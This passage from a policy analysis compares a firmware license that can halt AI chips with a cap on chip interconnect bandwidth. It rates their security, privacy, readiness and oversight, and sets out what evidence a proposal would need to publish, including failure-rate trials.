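| Does it work at the necessary scale, and for how long? | It could stop a smuggled chip within about 18 days, unless the chip never received the firmware. Missing: a public prototype. | DeepSeek trained V3 on chips with slower links, and newer methods need less bandwidth. Missing: how much the cap slowed training. |
| How does it affect security? | It adds code that can halt the chip. A stolen signing key would let smuggled chips run but expose no data. Missing: results from independent attack tests. | It adds no key and no code. |
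| How does it affect privacy and liberty? | The regulator sees no workload data, but may learn who owns which chips and can stop an owner by refusing a license. | It collects nothing and treats all buyers of the chip alike. |
| How does it affect commerce? | Foreign buyers may prefer chips that no American regulator can stop. Missing: how many would switch. | It slows harmless large jobs too. Missing: the cost to ordinary customers. |
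| What does it cost, and who pays? | Petrie estimates six months to build a sturdy version. Owners would pay for wrongful stops. Missing: the cost of running the licensing office. | The maker can adapt an existing design, and buyers pay through slower work. |
| Does it fit the law and other policies? | The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act neither orders nor forbids it. Missing: a clear legal basis for stopping a chip after its sale. | The 2022 export rule already used link speed as a test. |
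| What are the international effects? | Owners abroad would need another government's approval every few weeks. | No government gains power over a chip after its sale, but buyers may turn to uncapped foreign chips. |
| Can anyone oversee it? | Auditors could compare waiting times if the licensor logged requests. The log would not show motives. | Owners can measure the cap. Officials can review it but change it only for new chips. |
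| Added: can the regulator revoke permission? | Yes, within about 18 days. | No. |
| Added: what happens if it breaks? | The chip stops. Missing: a measured failure rate. | Nothing has to work after manufacture. |
| Added: what would the owner's attack cost? | One firmware flaw could free every chip. Missing: the cost per chip. | Nobody can unlock missing circuits. Bypassing fuses would take laboratory work on each chip. |

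The cap has the better answer in most rows, but a cap set too high to slow anyone would do just as well on security, privacy and oversight. The cap is weak on the first question, which the National Academies came closest to making a minimum requirement. Nvidia has shown that it can build chips with slower links, but nobody has shown that slower links keep a developer from training a powerful model. Under the license, stopping a chip would clearly prevent its use for training, but nobody has shown that the mechanism would withstand the owner's attempts to defeat it.

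The missing evidence about the cap would be much easier to get than the missing evidence about the license. A company with both H100s and H800s could run the same training job on each and publish the times. For the license, someone has to build the firmware, let outsiders attack it, and run it on enough chips to measure how often it fails.

### Ratings made for AI hardware

Two assessments deal with AI chips directly, using different methods. Drawing on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, O'Gara and colleagues discussed each mechanism's feasibility, possible attacks and open research questions, and examined the parts that mechanisms share. They found that ordinary computers already use many of these parts, but that researchers still need to adapt them to AI chips, protect them from tampering and keep them from interfering with training.

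Looking at parts is useful because a mechanism is only as ready as its least developed part. Petrie's license, for example, won't be ready until there is a usage meter that the owner can't reset.

Ansari instead rated whole mechanisms in April 2026. Ansari reviewed research published since 2022, combined overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms and placed them on a four-point scale adapted from engineers' technology readiness levels. When sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The ratings are one author's judgment of published work, without a survey of experts, and some mechanisms have different ratings for different versions:

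| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | It needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, limits on cluster size built outside the chip |
| Requires research and development | It is plausible but has no working prototype | Operation counters on the chip, workload reports, flexHEG, licenses enforced by hardware |
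| Speculative | It is an idea without a clear way to build it | Cluster limits inside the chip, training runs that several governments must approve |

The license and the cap both fit this scale badly. Ansari's account of licensing draws mainly on Petrie's 2025 circuit design, which is much harder to build than the 2024 firmware version. Limits on links inside the chip are rated as speculative, and Ansari repeats another paper's statement that chips with built-in networking limits do not exist. That is reasonable for a fixed set, which has to recognize its members, but not for a cap, since Nvidia announced a chip with slower links in 2022. Anyone who applied the ratings without checking the definitions would rank the cap below the license, even though Nvidia has sold chips of the first type and nobody has built the second.

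Ansari puts the total time for the least mature mechanisms at six to eight years or more, combining an estimate of up to four years for development with another four for the new chips to become widespread. Ansari also expects that chip manufacturing may spread to more countries by sometime between 2032 and 2036, after which a few allied governments could no longer require a feature in nearly every advanced chip. A license might therefore reach most chips only shortly before buyers could avoid it, which bears on the National Academies' question of how long an approach would stay effective.

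Ansari also clarifies the question about the owner by sorting attackers into three levels. Companies trying to avoid a rule would mostly look for software flaws, which existing protections can address in principle. Well-funded groups could also extract a key by disturbing a chip's voltage or measuring its power use, with equipment that anyone can buy. States could alter a chip's circuits in a laboratory, but probably not on thousands of chips, so Ansari considers their tampering during design or manufacture the greater danger.

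Ansari thinks the 40,000 transistors per security block in Petrie's newer design may be too few once designers add defenses against the second level of attacker. This doubt affects the design's rating.

Feasibility says little about resistance to abuse by the authority, which Ansari discusses but does not rate. The next table sorts some of the 20 mechanisms by how much power they would give a single company or government over an owner:

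| Ansari's feasibility rating | Less power over an owner | More power over an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Rough power monitoring | A cloud company's ability to cut off customers |
| Near-term | Location checks in software | Identity checks that decide who may rent chips |
| Requires research and development | Proof of how a model was trained | Off-switches in the chip |
| Speculative | Training runs that a majority of governments must approve | Remote disabling across borders, which Ansari rates speculative on political grounds |

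Both kinds of mechanism appear at every level of readiness. Cloud companies can already cut off customers, while the best safeguard against one government acting alone is still an idea. A regulator that picks the first mechanism that is ready could therefore end up with one that is easy to misuse. Ansari finds that the strongest tools for verification and enforcement also raise the most severe political objections, and that better engineering alone cannot resolve those objections.

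### What a proposal would have to publish

The Chip Security Act is not yet specific enough to test by the standard that Abelson and colleagues set. Its June 2026 text leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department, and nobody can estimate the security risk of a method the department has not named. Petrie's 2024 design comes much closer to meeting that standard because it specifies the license file and each step the chip takes. Ansari advises governments to fund research on immature mechanisms instead of passing laws that assume they exist, and Burga suggests staggering the deadlines so that features needing years of research are due later.

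For outsiders to answer the questions in the first table, a proposal needs to include:

- the rule it enforces, the chip models it covers and the kind of attacker it should withstand
- the firmware source code, the format of every message, and how much permanent memory the mechanism needs and the chip has free
- who holds each key, how often they use it and how they would replace it after a theft
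- what the chip does after each kind of fault, with the failure rate from a trial
- what independent attackers spent on the first chip and on each later one
- what the regulator learns, how long it keeps the information, and how an owner can challenge a refusal

Publishing so much would also help attackers. Levy and Robinson accepted that risk for phones and messaging apps. They reasoned that researchers study these products so closely that the details may well come out anyway, and that a sound design should survive disclosure. The argument is at least as strong for AI chips, because their owners can take them apart.

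A trial has to be large enough to reveal rare failures. If a mechanism runs without a wrongful stop, its true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about three divided by the number of chip-months tested. A license check that failed once per 4,000 chip-months would add about 1% to a very large cluster's interruptions. To show that the failure rate is lower than that, a maker would need 12,000 chip-months without a failure, such as 1,000 chips for a year. Showing a rate below one per 100,000 chip-months would take 300,000 chip-months, or 10,000 chips for two and a half years, which is half of the five years that 100 licenses of 18 days each would cover. A maker could finish in three months by testing 100,000 chips, but then a faulty license check could stop all of them at once.
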